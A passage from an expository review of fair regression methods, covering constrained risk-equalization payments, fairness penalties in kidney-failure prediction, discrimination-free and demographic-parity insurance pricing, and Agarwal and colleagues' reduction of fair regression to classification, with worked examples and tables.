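The regulator needs only the group's averages, which a sample survey can provide. But the higher weights also raise payments for people outside the group who share its characteristics, and do little to raise payments for members who lack them.

Dutch survey data show how large these side effects can be. In *Incorporating self-reported health measures in risk equalization through constrained regression*, Withagen-Koster, van Kleef and Eijkenaar (2020) used a survey of about 380,000 adults to constrain the payment formula. Ordinary regression underpaid by an average of 494 euros for people who called their health fair or poor, and overpaid by an average of 156 euros for people who called it good. The full constraint brought both averages to within one euro of zero. The researchers then split each group by whether the formula had a marker of illness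 for the person, such as certain prescriptions or hospital diagnoses.

| Self-rated health | Marker of illness in the formula | Mean residual, ordinary regression | Mean residual, full constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair or poor | Yes | −€455 | +€356 |
| Fair or poor | No | −€564 | −€608 |
| Good | Yes | +€479 | +€802 |
| Good | No | +€72 | −€209 |

Among people in fair or poor health, the formula replaced two underpayments with an overpayment for those who had a marker and a larger underpayment for those who did not. This gave insurers slightly more reason to avoid people who felt ill but had no marker. An auditor who checked only the two averages would still conclude that the constraint had worked. A limit on each group's total loss would prevent the overpayment and underpayment from cancelling out.

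The same thing may have happened in Zink and Rose's data. Their formula's mental health variables would have identified only 2.6% of people, although 13.8% had a relevant diagnosis. The constraint raised the payment for schizophrenia by 180%. The formula may therefore overpay insurers for patients with schizophrenia and still underpay them for people with disorders it does not include. Zink and Rose report errors only for the group as a whole, so their results cannot confirm this.

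Correcting the payment for one group can also harm or help others. When van Kleef and colleagues removed the underpayment for home care users, R² fell by only 0.3 percentage points, but the formula began to overpay by up to 1,280 euros for people with certain hospital diagnoses. The 91% of the population without such a diagnosis lost up to 40 euros each. The constraint did not cover people in moderate or worse health, but their underpayment also fell, from 331 to 118 euros.

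A weaker constraint may be a better compromise. Withagen-Koster and colleagues added up the absolute errors for the four groups in the table, weighted by group size. Reducing the original underpayment and overpayment by 40% gave the lowest total, 19% below that of ordinary regression, while reductions of 80% or more gave a higher total than ordinary regression. When the researchers gave more weight to underpayments and to groups with high spending, a 60% reduction was best. The best reduction also depends on which groups a regulator includes. Zink and Rose warn that this choice could favour large groups with well-funded advocates.

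### Several groups at risk of kidney failure

Zink and Rose's penalties protect one group at a time. In *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026; first posted December 2025) give each group its own penalty. They predicted which patients with chronic kidney disease would develop kidney failure, so that doctors could treat them earlier. They measure fairness by the *true positive rate* (sensitivity), which is the share of patients with kidney failure whom the model flags. Equalizing this rate across groups applies Cole's rule to medicine.

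Let Y be 1 if a patient develops kidney failure and 0 otherwise, and let P̂ be the predicted probability. For each group g, let T_g be the average P̂ among members who do develop kidney failure, and let T_r be the same average for the reference group, white patients. The model minimises

L = −Σ [Yᵢ ln P̂ᵢ + (1 − Yᵢ) ln(1 − P̂ᵢ)] + Σ_g λ_g n_g (T_r − T_g).

The first sum is the usual loss for predicting probabilities. The second increases the loss when patients in group g who develop kidney failure get lower probabilities than similar white patients. Standard software can approximate the solution by weighting patients differently. If λ is 0.05 for Black patients and zero for other groups, each Black patient with kidney failure gets a weight of about 1.76, and each white patient with kidney failure gets about 0.78.

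The researchers used primary care records from 67,901 high-risk patients, 2,817 of whom developed kidney failure in 2019. The model left out race and ethnicity and flagged patients with a predicted probability above 15%. To choose the λs, they drew many random sets of values and scored each set on accuracy and fairness, combining the gaps between groups in several ways. Each gap below is the true positive rate for white patients minus the rate for the other group, in percentage points.

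| Model | Accuracy | True positive rate | Black gap | Hispanic non-white gap | Asian gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 95% | 38% | 6 | 8 | 15 |
| Penalties chosen with groups weighted by size | 95% | 39% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Penalties chosen mainly for the worst-off group | 95% | 32% | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| An existing constrained method | 96% | 14% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nakamoto and colleagues emphasise the second row, where two of the gaps disappear without any apparent drawback. They attribute this result to equal group weights in their text, but to weighting by group size in their table. Weighting by size fits better with the large gap that remains for the smallest group. Only 104 Asian patients developed kidney failure, so a ten-point gap is about ten people.

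Accuracy is not very informative in this study, because a model that flagged nobody would be right about 96% of the time. The true positive rate matters more. For example, the model in the last row treats the groups equally but misses 86% of the patients who develop kidney failure.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. A separate table in the study lists the original model's true positive rate as 38% for both Black and white patients, 40% for Hispanic non-white patients and 19% for Asian patients. By those figures, only Asian patients were at a disadvantage under the original model, and the emphasised model reduced their gap the least. The tables also give two different counts of Hispanic non-white patients, 2,695 and 32,927.

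The outcome depends on medical care, as it did in the study of care management. A patient counted as having kidney failure if a doctor recorded the diagnosis or a blood test showed very poor kidney function. But 55% of patients had no result from that test in the two years before 2019. If doctors test one group less often, some of its cases will be missing from the records, and equal true positive rates among the recorded cases will not reveal the missing ones.

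All of these results concern a yes-or-no outcome within a single year. For amounts, Nakamoto and colleagues give formulas but report no experiments with them. The formulas add a penalty to the squared error for each group's mean residual relative to the reference group's. The penalties are not squared, so a large λ would reward overprediction for the protected groups, as it did in Zink and Rose's insurance data.

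## Insurance premiums: requiring the same distribution of prices in every group

An insurer sets a premium mainly by predicting the customer's claims, then adds an amount for expenses and profit. It doesn't apply a threshold to the prediction, so any difference between two groups' predicted claims also appears in their premiums.

Hardy (2023), in *Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, describes Tom and Jane, who have had identical careers. Both retire at 65 with $1 million in savings and use it to buy a lifetime pension. Tom gets $6,500 a month and Jane gets $5,000, because women live longer on average.

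Under *actuarial fairness*, a premium equals the customer's expected losses. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) calls this the traditional benchmark. Ignoring interest, Tom's payments use up his savings in about 13 years, and Jane's use up hers in about 17. If 65-year-old women live about four years longer than men of the same age, the insurer expects to pay each of them the same total, and neither subsidises the other. Under the opposing principle, *solidarity*, customers share costs that nobody chose. Jane did not choose her sex, and a month's rent costs her as much as it costs Tom. Hardy describes the choice as one between insurance as an economic commodity and as a social good.

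European Union law has moved towards solidarity in its treatment of sex. A 2004 directive banned insurers from using sex to set premiums and benefits, but let member states exempt differences based on sound statistics. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged the exemption, and in March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down with effect from December 2012. The ruling helps women who buy pensions but disadvantages young women who buy car insurance, because they have fewer serious accidents than young men. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023) write in *Insurance Pricing* that EU rules bar insurers from pricing by sex directly or indirectly.

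### Removing sex from the formula

It is not enough to remove sex from the pricing factors and keep the rest, though this is the obvious way to comply. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) show why in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, using invented figures for health insurance. Each cell gives the number of claims, the number of customers and the claims per customer.

| | Women | Men | Both |
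|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 32 from 133 (0.241) | 4 from 24 (0.167) | 36 from 157 (0.229) |
| Non-smokers | 28 from 131 (0.214) | 48 from 301 (0.159) | 76 from 432 (0.176) |

An insurer that ignores sex uses the last column and charges smokers 30% more than non-smokers. But smoking raises claims by only 13% among women and 5% among men. Most of the surcharge arises because 85% of the smokers are women, and women claim more often. Actuaries call this indirect charge for sex *proxy discrimination*.

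Write X for the characteristics that the insurer may use, A for the protected attribute and Y for the claims. The best prediction is μ(x, a) = E[Y | X = x, A = a]. An insurer that ignores A in effect charges

Σₐ μ(x, a) P(A = a | X = x),

where the weights are the shares of women and men among people with the same characteristics. Lindholm and colleagues replace them with the shares among all customers:

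Σₐ μ(x, a) P(A = a).

They call the result the *discrimination-free premium*. In the example, women make up 45% of all customers, so smokers pay for about 0.200 claims (0.45 × 0.241 + 0.55 × 0.167) and non-smokers for 0.184. The surcharge falls to 9%, between the true effects of smoking for women and for men.

The formula still lets the insurer use useful information. Diabetes, for example, predicts health costs but is also more common in some ethnic groups. An insurer can charge for diabetes itself, but not for what can be inferred from it about a customer's ethnicity.

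However, the insurer needs to know the sex of the customers in its records to calculate a price that does not depend on sex. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with privacy. The premiums may also fail to cover the claims. In the example, they pay for only 110.8 of the customers' 112 claims. The insurer can correct the total afterwards. It can also choose different weights, an option that *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) mentions.

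Discrimination-free premiums do not satisfy demographic parity. Half of the women smoke but only 7% of the men do, so more women pay the higher price.

| How the insurer sets premiums | Women's average | Men's average | Women pay more by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prediction, using sex | 0.227 | 0.160 | 42% |
| Ignoring sex | 0.203 | 0.180 | 13% |
| Discrimination-free | 0.192 | 0.185 | 4% |

Actuaries disagree about whether the last 4% is a problem. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, defend such differences with an artificial example. One customer trait, X₁, determines the expected claims, and another, X₂, affects only how much the claims vary. The protected attribute has a correlation of 0.1 with X₁ and 0.9 with X₂, but adds no information about claims once both traits are known. The natural price is X₁, which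 seems to discriminate against nobody but fails demographic parity, separation and sufficiency.

The price fails sufficiency only because X₂ makes the spread of claims differ among customers who pay the same price. It is still calibrated within groups, so an insurer that cares only about average claims has little reason to worry about this failure.

The failure of demographic parity is more serious. A second insurer whose customers show no correlation between X₁ and the protected attribute could use X₁ freely, while the first could not. Lindholm and colleagues conclude that parity would distort the market and that the first insurer could only charge everyone the same price. The second conclusion is mistaken, because the first insurer could base its price on 0.9X₁ − 0.1X₂. This combination is uncorrelated with the protected attribute and, since all three variables are jointly normal, also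 independent of it. The resulting price satisfies parity and has a correlation of 0.99 with the natural price, but it varies with X₂, which has no effect on customers' expected claims.

### Equal shares above every price

For premiums, demographic parity means that for every price t and any two groups a and b,

P(Ŷ ≤ t | A = a) = P(Ŷ ≤ t | A = b).

The share of a group that pays more than t is one minus this probability, so parity again means equal selection rates at every threshold. The largest gap between two groups' rates at any threshold is the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance*. It is 0 under perfect parity and 1 if everyone in one group pays more than everyone in the other.

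For example, an insurer's best predictions might be spread evenly from $400 to $800 in one group and from $600 to $1,400 in a second group of equal size. Premiums are above $800 for 75% of the second group and nobody in the first. This is the largest gap at any threshold, so the KS distance is 0.75.

Charging everyone $800 would achieve parity, but the safest customers would then pay as much as the riskiest. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, proved which premiums achieve parity with the smallest possible mean squared error. The insurer can calculate them in four steps:

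1. Make the best prediction for the customer, using the group as well as everything else.
2. Find the customer's rank u within the group, from 0 for the lowest prediction to 1 for the highest.
3. Look up the prediction at rank u in every group.
4. Charge the average of these predictions, weighted by the size of each group.

Let F_a(t) be the share of group a with predictions of at most t, let Q_a(u) be the prediction at rank u, and let p_a be the group's share of all customers. A customer in group a with a best prediction of μ then pays

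Σ_b p_b Q_b(u), where u = F_a(μ).

In the example, the prediction at rank u is 400 + 400u in the first group and 600 + 800u in the second. The average is 500 + 600u, so the new premiums run from $500 to $1,100 in both groups.

| Rank within the group | Best prediction, first group | Best prediction, second group | Premium under parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $400 | $600 | $500 |
| One quarter | $500 | $800 | $650 |
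| Median | $600 | $1,000 | $800 |
| Three quarters | $700 | $1,200 | $950 |
| Highest | $800 | $1,400 | $1,100 |

Within each group, riskier customers still pay more. The average premium over all customers stays at $800, so the insurer's revenue does not change unless customers leave.

### The Wasserstein distance and the cost in accuracy

Requiring the same distribution in both groups makes premiums less accurate because they depart from the best predictions. The mean squared error of any premium equals that of the best prediction plus the mean squared difference between the premium and the best prediction. The insurer should therefore keep this difference as small as possible while giving both groups the same distribution.

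The *Wasserstein distance* measures how much movement it takes to turn one distribution into another. For two equally long lists of premiums, each premium in one list is paired with a premium in the other so that the mean squared difference is as small as possible, and the distance is the square root of that mean. The best pairing always matches premiums by rank, the lowest with the lowest and so on up. If one list contains $400 and $800 and the other $600 and $1,400, pairing by rank gives differences of $200 and $600, whose squares add up to 400,000. The opposite pairing gives differences of $1,000 and $200, whose squares add up to 1,040,000. This is why the second step of the procedure uses ranks.

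For whole distributions, the squared distance is

W² = ∫₀¹ (Q₁(u) − Q₂(u))² du.

In the example, the groups' premiums differ by 200 + 400u dollars at rank u, so W is about $416. The fair distribution is the *barycentre* of the two original ones, a kind of weighted average of distributions. Since the groups are equally large, each moves half the distance between them, and the root-mean-square change in premiums is about $208. Charging everyone $800 would make that change about $271.

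With two groups, requiring parity adds at least p₁p₂W² to the mean squared error, where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares of the population and W measures how far apart their best predictions are. A better algorithm can only bring the added error closer to this minimum.

The theorem assumes that predictions vary continuously, because tied customers have no definite rank. Chzhen and colleagues break ties by adding a tiny random amount to each prediction. Their procedure works with any prediction model, and the ranking steps need only a sample of customers from each group, not their claims records. If the smaller group's sample has 10,000 people, the KS distance will be at most 0.06 on average, however inaccurate the model is.

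### Experiments on crime rates and grades

Chzhen and colleagues tested the procedure on five datasets, none of them from insurance. They split each dataset at random 30 times, each time training on 70% of the records and testing on the rest. The table compares an ordinary random forest with an adjusted one. The errors are mean squared errors, and their scale differs from row to row.

| Outcome predicted | Protected attribute | Error, ordinary | Error, adjusted | KS distance, ordinary | KS distance, adjusted |
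|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime in 1,994 US communities | race | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Grades of 20,649 law students | race | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Grades in a US survey of young people | race | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Final grades of 649 Portuguese pupils | gender | 3.59 | 4.18 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| First-semester grades of 5,000 university students | gender | 1.31 | 1.49 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

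The adjustment nearly eliminated the KS distance on every dataset except the crime data, and it raised the error by 14% to 65%. Chzhen and colleagues emphasise that their method loses less accuracy than it gains in fairness. In one comparison, it was 30% less accurate than a rival fair method but had a KS distance 82% smaller. Such percentages are hard to weigh against each other. On the university data, for example, the two rival methods for random forests already had a KS distance of 0.02, so hardly any student would notice the 50% improvement from reducing it to 0.01.

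The result for law students is puzzling because the theorem implies that parity usually adds little error when the groups' predictions are already similar, yet the error rose by 39% to close a gap of 0.11. Some of the increase probably comes from estimation and tuning. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, trained a neural network on data from the same survey, with a penalty on the Wasserstein distance between the groups' internal representations. The strongest penalty reduced the KS distance from 0.30 to 0.05, while the error rose only from 0.034 to 0.035. The ordinary models in the two experiments had such different gaps that the researchers must have prepared the data differently, so the results are not strictly comparable. They do suggest that the increase in error measured in an experiment can depend as much on the method as on parity.

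### When the insurer may not use the group

The four steps require the insurer to know each customer's group and use it to set the price. As a result, two customers who both have expected claims of $700 can pay different premiums. The customer in the first group, where $700 is a high prediction (rank 0.75), pays $950. The customer in the second group, where it is a low prediction (rank 0.125), pays $575. If the groups are men and women, this is direct discrimination under EU rules, even though the steps are meant to give both groups the same distribution of premiums.

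Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, worked out the best premiums for an insurer that must achieve parity between two groups without using the group itself. The solution is again a barycentre, but it has no simple formula. The premium depends on two quantities, the best prediction from the permitted characteristics and an estimate of which group the customer belongs to:

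Δ(x) ∝ P(A = 1 | X = x) / p₁ − P(A = 2 | X = x) / p₂.

The insurer therefore guesses each customer's group instead of looking it up, which Divol and Gaucher consider a form of indirect disparate treatment. Customers can pay more because of characteristics that reveal their group but have nothing to do with their claims, as happens with X₂ in the price based on 0.9X₁ − 0.1X₂. The method can also charge one person more than another in the same group whose expected claims are higher. Requiring parity while banning the use of the protected attribute can thus make prices harder to justify to individual customers.

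Divol and Gaucher also show when fair regression and fair classification are equivalent. A lender that predicts whether borrowers will repay may need the best classifier with demographic parity at each of several approval standards. If the best fair classifier for a stricter standard never approves anyone rejected by the one for a more lenient standard, the lender can use one fair score with a different threshold for each standard. Otherwise, the best fair score gives a worse classifier than the best fair one at some threshold. If the lender may use the protected attribute, thresholds on the best fair score always give the best fair classifiers.

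### Other losses, several attributes and partial parity

Averaging the groups' predictions is the best solution for squared error, but not for every measure of error. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generalises the theorem by converting each person's prediction into a rank within their group, as before, and then fitting a single rising curve that turns ranks into final predictions. Every such curve satisfies parity because each group has the same distribution of ranks, so the analyst can choose the curve that minimises their chosen measure of error without adding a further fairness constraint.

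For counts, such as the number of claims, minimising the standard loss also gives the weighted average of expected counts. Minimising absolute error can give a different result. If the first group made up 90% of customers and claims were perfectly predictable, the weighted average at the median would be 0.9 × $600 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $640. Minimising absolute error would give $600, the larger group's own premium, and the insurer would not cover its costs.

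On the crime data, Feng and colleagues predicted three percentiles of the crime rate with lower error than an earlier method for fair percentiles, while keeping the KS distance low. Their proof assumes that people with the same best prediction have the same distribution of outcomes. This assumption may not hold for insurance customers, since two people can both have expected claims of $1,000, one from routine visits and the other from a small chance of major surgery.

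Insurers may also need to protect several attributes at once. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes a barycentre for this too, but it constrains conditional averages rather than requiring demographic parity.

Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, argue that full parity is often too restrictive and impose it only at chosen points. Regulators already do something similar. EU and UK rules on pay require employers to report medians and quartiles, and American lending audits compare approval rates at the cutoffs that lenders actually use. For thresholds z₁, z₂ and so on, the constraint is

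P(Ŷ ≤ z_m | A = a) = ℓ_m for every group a,

where ℓ_m is the share of each group that should fall at or below z_m.

A regulator might demand that half of each group pay no more than $800. In the example with two equally large groups, the insurer could meet this demand with the smallest root-mean-square change in premiums by raising every premium between $600 and $800 in the first group to just above $800, and lowering every premium between $800 and $1,000 in the second group to $800. All other premiums would stay at their best predictions. The change would be about $71 instead of $208.

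This saving has two drawbacks. Almost nobody in the first group would pay noticeably more than $800, while half of the second group would pay between $1,000 and $1,400. A customer in the first group with expected claims of $599 would pay $599, but one with expected claims of $601 would pay about $800. Charpentier and colleagues warn that disparities can go undetected outside the monitored points and that small differences near a cutoff can have large effects. They recommend testing other thresholds and checking the rest of the distribution.

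### Who pays for parity

Zhao proved that if average outcomes differ between two groups, parity forces a substantial error on at least one of them. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the root-mean-square errors in the two groups, measured against the actual outcomes, and let W be the Wasserstein distance between the groups' actual outcomes. Any predictions that satisfy parity then have

ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ W.

If the best predictions in the example equal the customers' true costs, the two errors are $208 each, which add up to the minimum of $416. For average absolute errors, the minimum is the difference between the groups' average outcomes, which is $400 here.

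Zhao also warns that a small overall error can hide a large one for a minority. If the first group makes up 90% of customers, its root-mean-square error is $42, while the second group's is $375. The overall error is $125, less than the $208 it would be if the groups were the same size. Zhao therefore recommends giving both groups the same weight when averaging their errors.

A large error can benefit a group. In this example, the minority receives an average discount of $360. If the cheaper group were the minority, it would instead pay an average surcharge of $360. An auditor therefore needs to know the sign of the residuals as well as their size.

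Individual customers can lose even if their group gains little or nothing. *Implementing Fair Regression In The Real World* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021), a study for the insurer AXA, compared predictions for the same cases with and without a parity constraint. It used public datasets and an algorithm that approximates parity by solving classification problems. On the crime data, where rates run from 0 to 1, one version of the algorithm reduced the KS distance from 0.48 to 0.06. Predictions fell by 0.06 on average, but one community's fell by 0.72 and another's rose by 0.12. Ruf and Detyniecki argue that if these were premiums, customers with large increases would move to a competitor and the lower average would reduce the insurer's revenue.

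They suggest several repairs, whose effects are easy to calculate for the two equally large groups:

- *Cap the increases.* Nobody pays more than before, and the second group keeps its discounts. Revenue falls by 12.5%, and parity fails again, because the first group pays $400 to $800 and the second $500 to $1,100.
- *Lower every premium by the largest increase.* That increase is $300, so both groups pay $200 to $800. Parity holds and nobody pays more than before, but revenue falls by 37.5%.
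- *Keep the average constant.* Adding or subtracting the same amount for everyone restores the original revenue without affecting parity, but some customers still face large increases.

The last repair shows that parity does not have to reduce revenue. Individual losses are harder to avoid. Even under the best possible solution, the riskiest customer in the first group pays $300 more than before. The changes of 0.72 and 0.12 on the crime data are for single communities under one approximate algorithm, so they are a poor guide to what a typical insurance customer would face.

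The remaining objection is that premiums under parity don't reflect real differences in cost. In the example, the first group pays on average a third more than it costs. A competitor not bound by parity could offer that group lower prices, and if the whole group left, the original insurer would have to cover average costs of $1,000 with average premiums of $800. Lindholm and colleagues warn that any ban on using customers' characteristics can cause such *adverse selection*. Parity is therefore much easier to sustain if the law requires it of every insurer and customers cannot easily go without cover. Risk adjustment payments address the same problem in health insurance.

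Chzhen and colleagues motivate parity with the example of salaries, which may themselves reflect discrimination. Insurance claims are usually real expenses, so the case for parity in premiums rests more on solidarity than on correcting a biased record. Tom and Jane differ only in sex, so a unisex pension satisfies both parity and discrimination-free pricing. The two approaches give different results when groups also differ in something else that affects costs, such as smoking. Lindholm and colleagues note that the European Commission's guidelines allow insurers to use genuine risk factors even when they are correlated with sex. Parity would therefore go further than EU law requires, because women as a group could not be charged more than men even if more of them smoked.

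## Law school grades and crime rates: solving fair regression with classification tools

A predicted grade of 2.5 can be split into three answers: yes to "at least 1?", yes to "at least 2?" and no to "at least 3?". If any amount can be broken down like this, researchers can apply classification tools to regression too, so the focus on classification matters less. In *Fair Regression* (2019), Agarwal, Dudík and Wu built an algorithm on this idea and tested it partly on US law students' grades and on crime rates in US communities. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) calls both datasets standard benchmarks.

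### Two datasets made for other purposes

The law school data come from a survey of 163 US law schools that the Law School Admission Council began in 1991 to study who passes the bar exam. Fairness researchers usually use the data to predict students' first-year grades from facts such as admission test scores and family income. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, explain that these grades are relative to other students at the same school, so an average student at the most selective school has the same grade as an average student at the least selective one. The data also leave out applicants who never got into law school, although an admissions office has to judge them too.

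The crime data describe 1,994 communities. They combine the 1990 census, a 1990 survey of police departments and the FBI's crime figures for 1995, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009). *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that the data's creators wanted to help police departments find similar communities and learn from each other. Redmond's *us_crime* (2014) lists 1,871 of the 1,994 records as missing at least one value. The police survey covered only departments with at least 100 officers and a sample of smaller ones, according to OpenML, another repository. The FBI's figures also count only crimes reported to the police.

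A more basic problem is that the data describe communities, not individual people. A community with a white majority can have many Black residents, so equal treatment of communities does not imply equal treatment of people. It is also unclear whether a high predicted crime rate would hurt a community, because if a city responded by sending more police, some residents would welcome them and others would not.

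Researchers define the groups differently. Agarwal and colleagues compare communities with and without a white majority. Steinberg and colleagues protect communities where more than half the residents are Black, while *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a study that uses a threshold of 6%. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) splits the communities almost evenly, into 1,032 and 962. Berk and colleagues write that they protect the 227 communities where Black residents are the largest group, but the data fields they name, such as "blackPerCap", appear to hold income per head. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) takes the share of Black residents from a different field, "racepctblack". If Berk and colleagues did use the income fields, their 227 communities are those where Black residents have the highest average incomes.

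The law data vary as well. Berk and colleagues predict whether students pass the bar exam, while Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2020) say in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* that they predict undergraduate grades. The ordinary model's mean squared error on the law data is 0.142 in their experiment, 0.073 in Xi and Yu's *FairReweighing* (2025), and 0.046 in the experiment by Chzhen and colleagues described earlier. All three papers report about 0.02 on the crime data. Results for law students are therefore rarely comparable across papers, even when the dataset has the same name.

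### Turning a grade into yes-or-no questions

Agarwal and colleagues scale all outcomes to between 0 and 1 and divide that range into a grid of N equal steps. They round each prediction down to the grid and measure its error from the middle of its step. They then replace the error with a sum of changes in error, one for each threshold the prediction reaches.

A student might have a true grade of 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, with thresholds at 1, 2 and 3. Predictions between 0 and 1 count as 0.5, those between 1 and 2 as 1.5, and so on.

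| Question | Squared error if no | Squared error if yes | Better answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1? | 3.61 | 0.81 | yes | 2.80 |
| At least 2? | 0.81 | 0.01 | yes | 0.80 |
| At least 3? | 0.01 | 1.21 | no | 1.20 |

Each row is a yes-or-no problem, and the weight is the price of answering it wrongly. A prediction of 2.5 answers all three correctly, and its squared error is 3.61 − 2.80 − 0.80 = 0.01. In general, the cost of a "yes" at threshold z for a person with true outcome y is

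ℓ(y, z + α/2) − ℓ(y, z − α/2),

where ℓ is the loss, meaning the chosen measure of error, and α = 1/N is the width of a step. A negative cost means that "yes" is the better answer. One underlying score answers all the questions for a person, so the answers cannot contradict each other by putting a grade above 3 but below 2.

The grid also makes demographic parity manageable. Full parity requires the same share of each group to be above every possible threshold, which means infinitely many conditions. Rounded predictions can change only at grid points, so N conditions per group are enough. But the guarantee covers only the rounded predictions. With steps of 0.025, predictions of 0.51 for one group and 0.52 for another round to the same value, but an institution that used the unrounded predictions would rank the second group higher.

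Agarwal and colleagues used 40 steps and proved that rounding raises the average loss by at most one step, or 0.025. This bound offers little reassurance for the crime data, where an ordinary model's total squared error is about 0.02. The typical increase is much smaller, about 0.00005 in mean squared error if predictions are spread evenly within each step and rounded to the middle. Charpentier and colleagues also prove, for their own version of parity at chosen points, that the effect of using a grid shrinks to zero as the grid gets finer.

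A grid works less well for amounts with a few very large values. If insurance claims run from $0 to $1 million, 40 equal steps are $25,000 wide, and nearly every customer falls into the first step. An analyst can use more steps, space them unevenly or cap the largest claims. These choices don't arise for a classifier that predicts only "yes" or "no", and each one affects which disparities the algorithm can detect.

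### A game between accuracy and parity

For each group a and threshold z, let the gap be

γ(a, z) = P(Ŷ ≥ z | A = a) − P(Ŷ ≥ z).

The constraint limits each gap to at most ε in either direction. Setting ε to zero requires full parity, while a higher value can improve accuracy by allowing some disparity. The largest gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between one group and the whole population, rather than between two groups.

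The algorithm finds a solution by simulating a game. The first player chooses a predictor and tries to minimise

average loss + Σ λ(a, z) × (|γ(a, z)| − ε).

The second player sets the penalties λ, which must be nonnegative and have a bounded total, and tries to maximize the same quantity by raising the penalties on the constraints that the current predictor violates most. The first player then trains a new predictor against these penalties, and the game continues until neither player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy.

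The penalties change the costs of the yes-or-no questions. Suppose too many members of one group have predicted grades of at least 3, and the group is a share p of all students. The cost of a "yes" at that threshold then rises by λ(1/p − 1) for each member and falls by λ for everyone else. Suppose also that there are two equally large groups, λ is 1.5, and the student with a true grade of 2.4 belongs to the other group. Her cost for a "yes" at 3 falls from 1.20 to −0.30, which favors predicting a grade of at least 3 for her. Over many students, such changes bring the groups' distributions of predicted grades closer together.

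The algorithm produces a collection of predictors, one from each round. For each prediction, it picks one at random, so two students with identical records can get different predicted grades. Averaging the predictors would avoid this, but the averages might no longer satisfy parity. Agarwal and colleagues accept the randomness because it allows a better balance between accuracy and fairness.

They prove that with enough data, the loss comes close to the best achievable under the constraint and the gaps come close to their limits. For common types of model, the remaining error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. The guarantee for the gaps depends on the number of people in each group, so it is weakest for small minorities.

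Unlike the exact solution for insurance premiums, this method needs the protected attribute only for training, not for prediction. It also works with many types of model and measures of error. However, it requires a lot of computation, since 1,000 students and 40 thresholds produce 40,000 yes-or-no questions in every round. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also tried a shortcut. They calculated the single grade that would minimise the combined costs for each student, then fitted an ordinary regression to those adjusted grades. On 1,000 law students, one round of training took about 3.5 seconds this way, compared with 19 seconds for classification. The shortcut usually worked about as well, but it is a heuristic and loses the guarantee.

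### What the reduction achieved

Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with a linear regression whose predictions are uncorrelated with the protected attribute. Their method did at least as well on both the law and crime data. It greatly reduced the disparity among law students with little loss of accuracy, but it lost more accuracy on the crime data. They published these results only as charts.

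In Xi and Yu's later rerun, the share of variation that the model explained fell from 52.6% to 52.2% on the law data and from 62.6% to 54.8% on the crime data. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases* found the same contrast with a different method for linear models. Its measure of accuracy fell by about 15–20% on the crime data, while accuracy elsewhere remained competitive.

A third test used census data to estimate each person's probability of earning more than $50,000 a year, with gender as the protected attribute. Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with an older fair classification algorithm that enforces parity at only one threshold. The older algorithm did slightly better, even when they measured disparity at every threshold. They attribute this to their shortcut. The result also suggests that when the outcome is yes-or-no, a classification tool can also be good enough for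 producing scores.

### A ceiling on each group's error

The second constraint that Agarwal and colleagues propose is *bounded group loss*. No group's average loss may exceed a set level ζ:

E[ℓ(Y, Ŷ) | A = a] ≤ ζ for every group a.

This limits inaccuracy, so it suits cases where people mainly want accurate predictions. It does not require equal errors, which an algorithm could achieve by making predictions worse for the group that is easier to predict.

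The algorithm is a similar game, but it needs neither a grid nor classification. If a group's loss is above the ceiling, the second player raises the penalty λ for that group, and the first player retrains with more weight on that group's members. If the group makes up a tenth of the sample, a λ of 0.1 doubles each member's weight. Sometimes no available predictor can meet the ceiling for every group. Agarwal and colleagues consider this useful to know, because it shows that the analyst needs to collect more data on the groups that exceed it or find characteristics that better predict their outcomes. They did not test the constraint in their experiments.

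The ceiling depends on how the analyst measures loss. Suppose a model predicts 150 crimes per 100,000 people in a community that had 100, and 1,100 in a community that had 1,000. The first error is 50, or 50% of the true rate, while the second is 100, or 10% of the true rate. If the communities belong to different groups, the choice between absolute and percentage error determines which group has the larger loss.

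Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Error Parity Fairness*, warn that absolute errors are rarely the right choice, because overprediction and underprediction usually have different consequences. Squared errors also ignore direction unless the analyst keeps the original sign, and mean residuals let opposite errors within a group cancel out. Gursoy and Kakadiaris instead test whether errors have the same distribution in every group.

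### Penalties on pairs with similar outcomes

Parity and bounded group loss both avoid the hardest part of separation, which is finding people with the same true outcome when hardly any two outcomes are identical. Berk and colleagues solve this by comparing people whose outcomes are close. They form pairs with one person i from the first group and one person j from the second, and give each pair the weight

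d = exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)²),

with outcomes measured in standard deviations. A pair with equal outcomes has a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.37 for outcomes one standard deviation apart and to 0.02 for outcomes two apart.

They then add one of two penalties to the model's loss:

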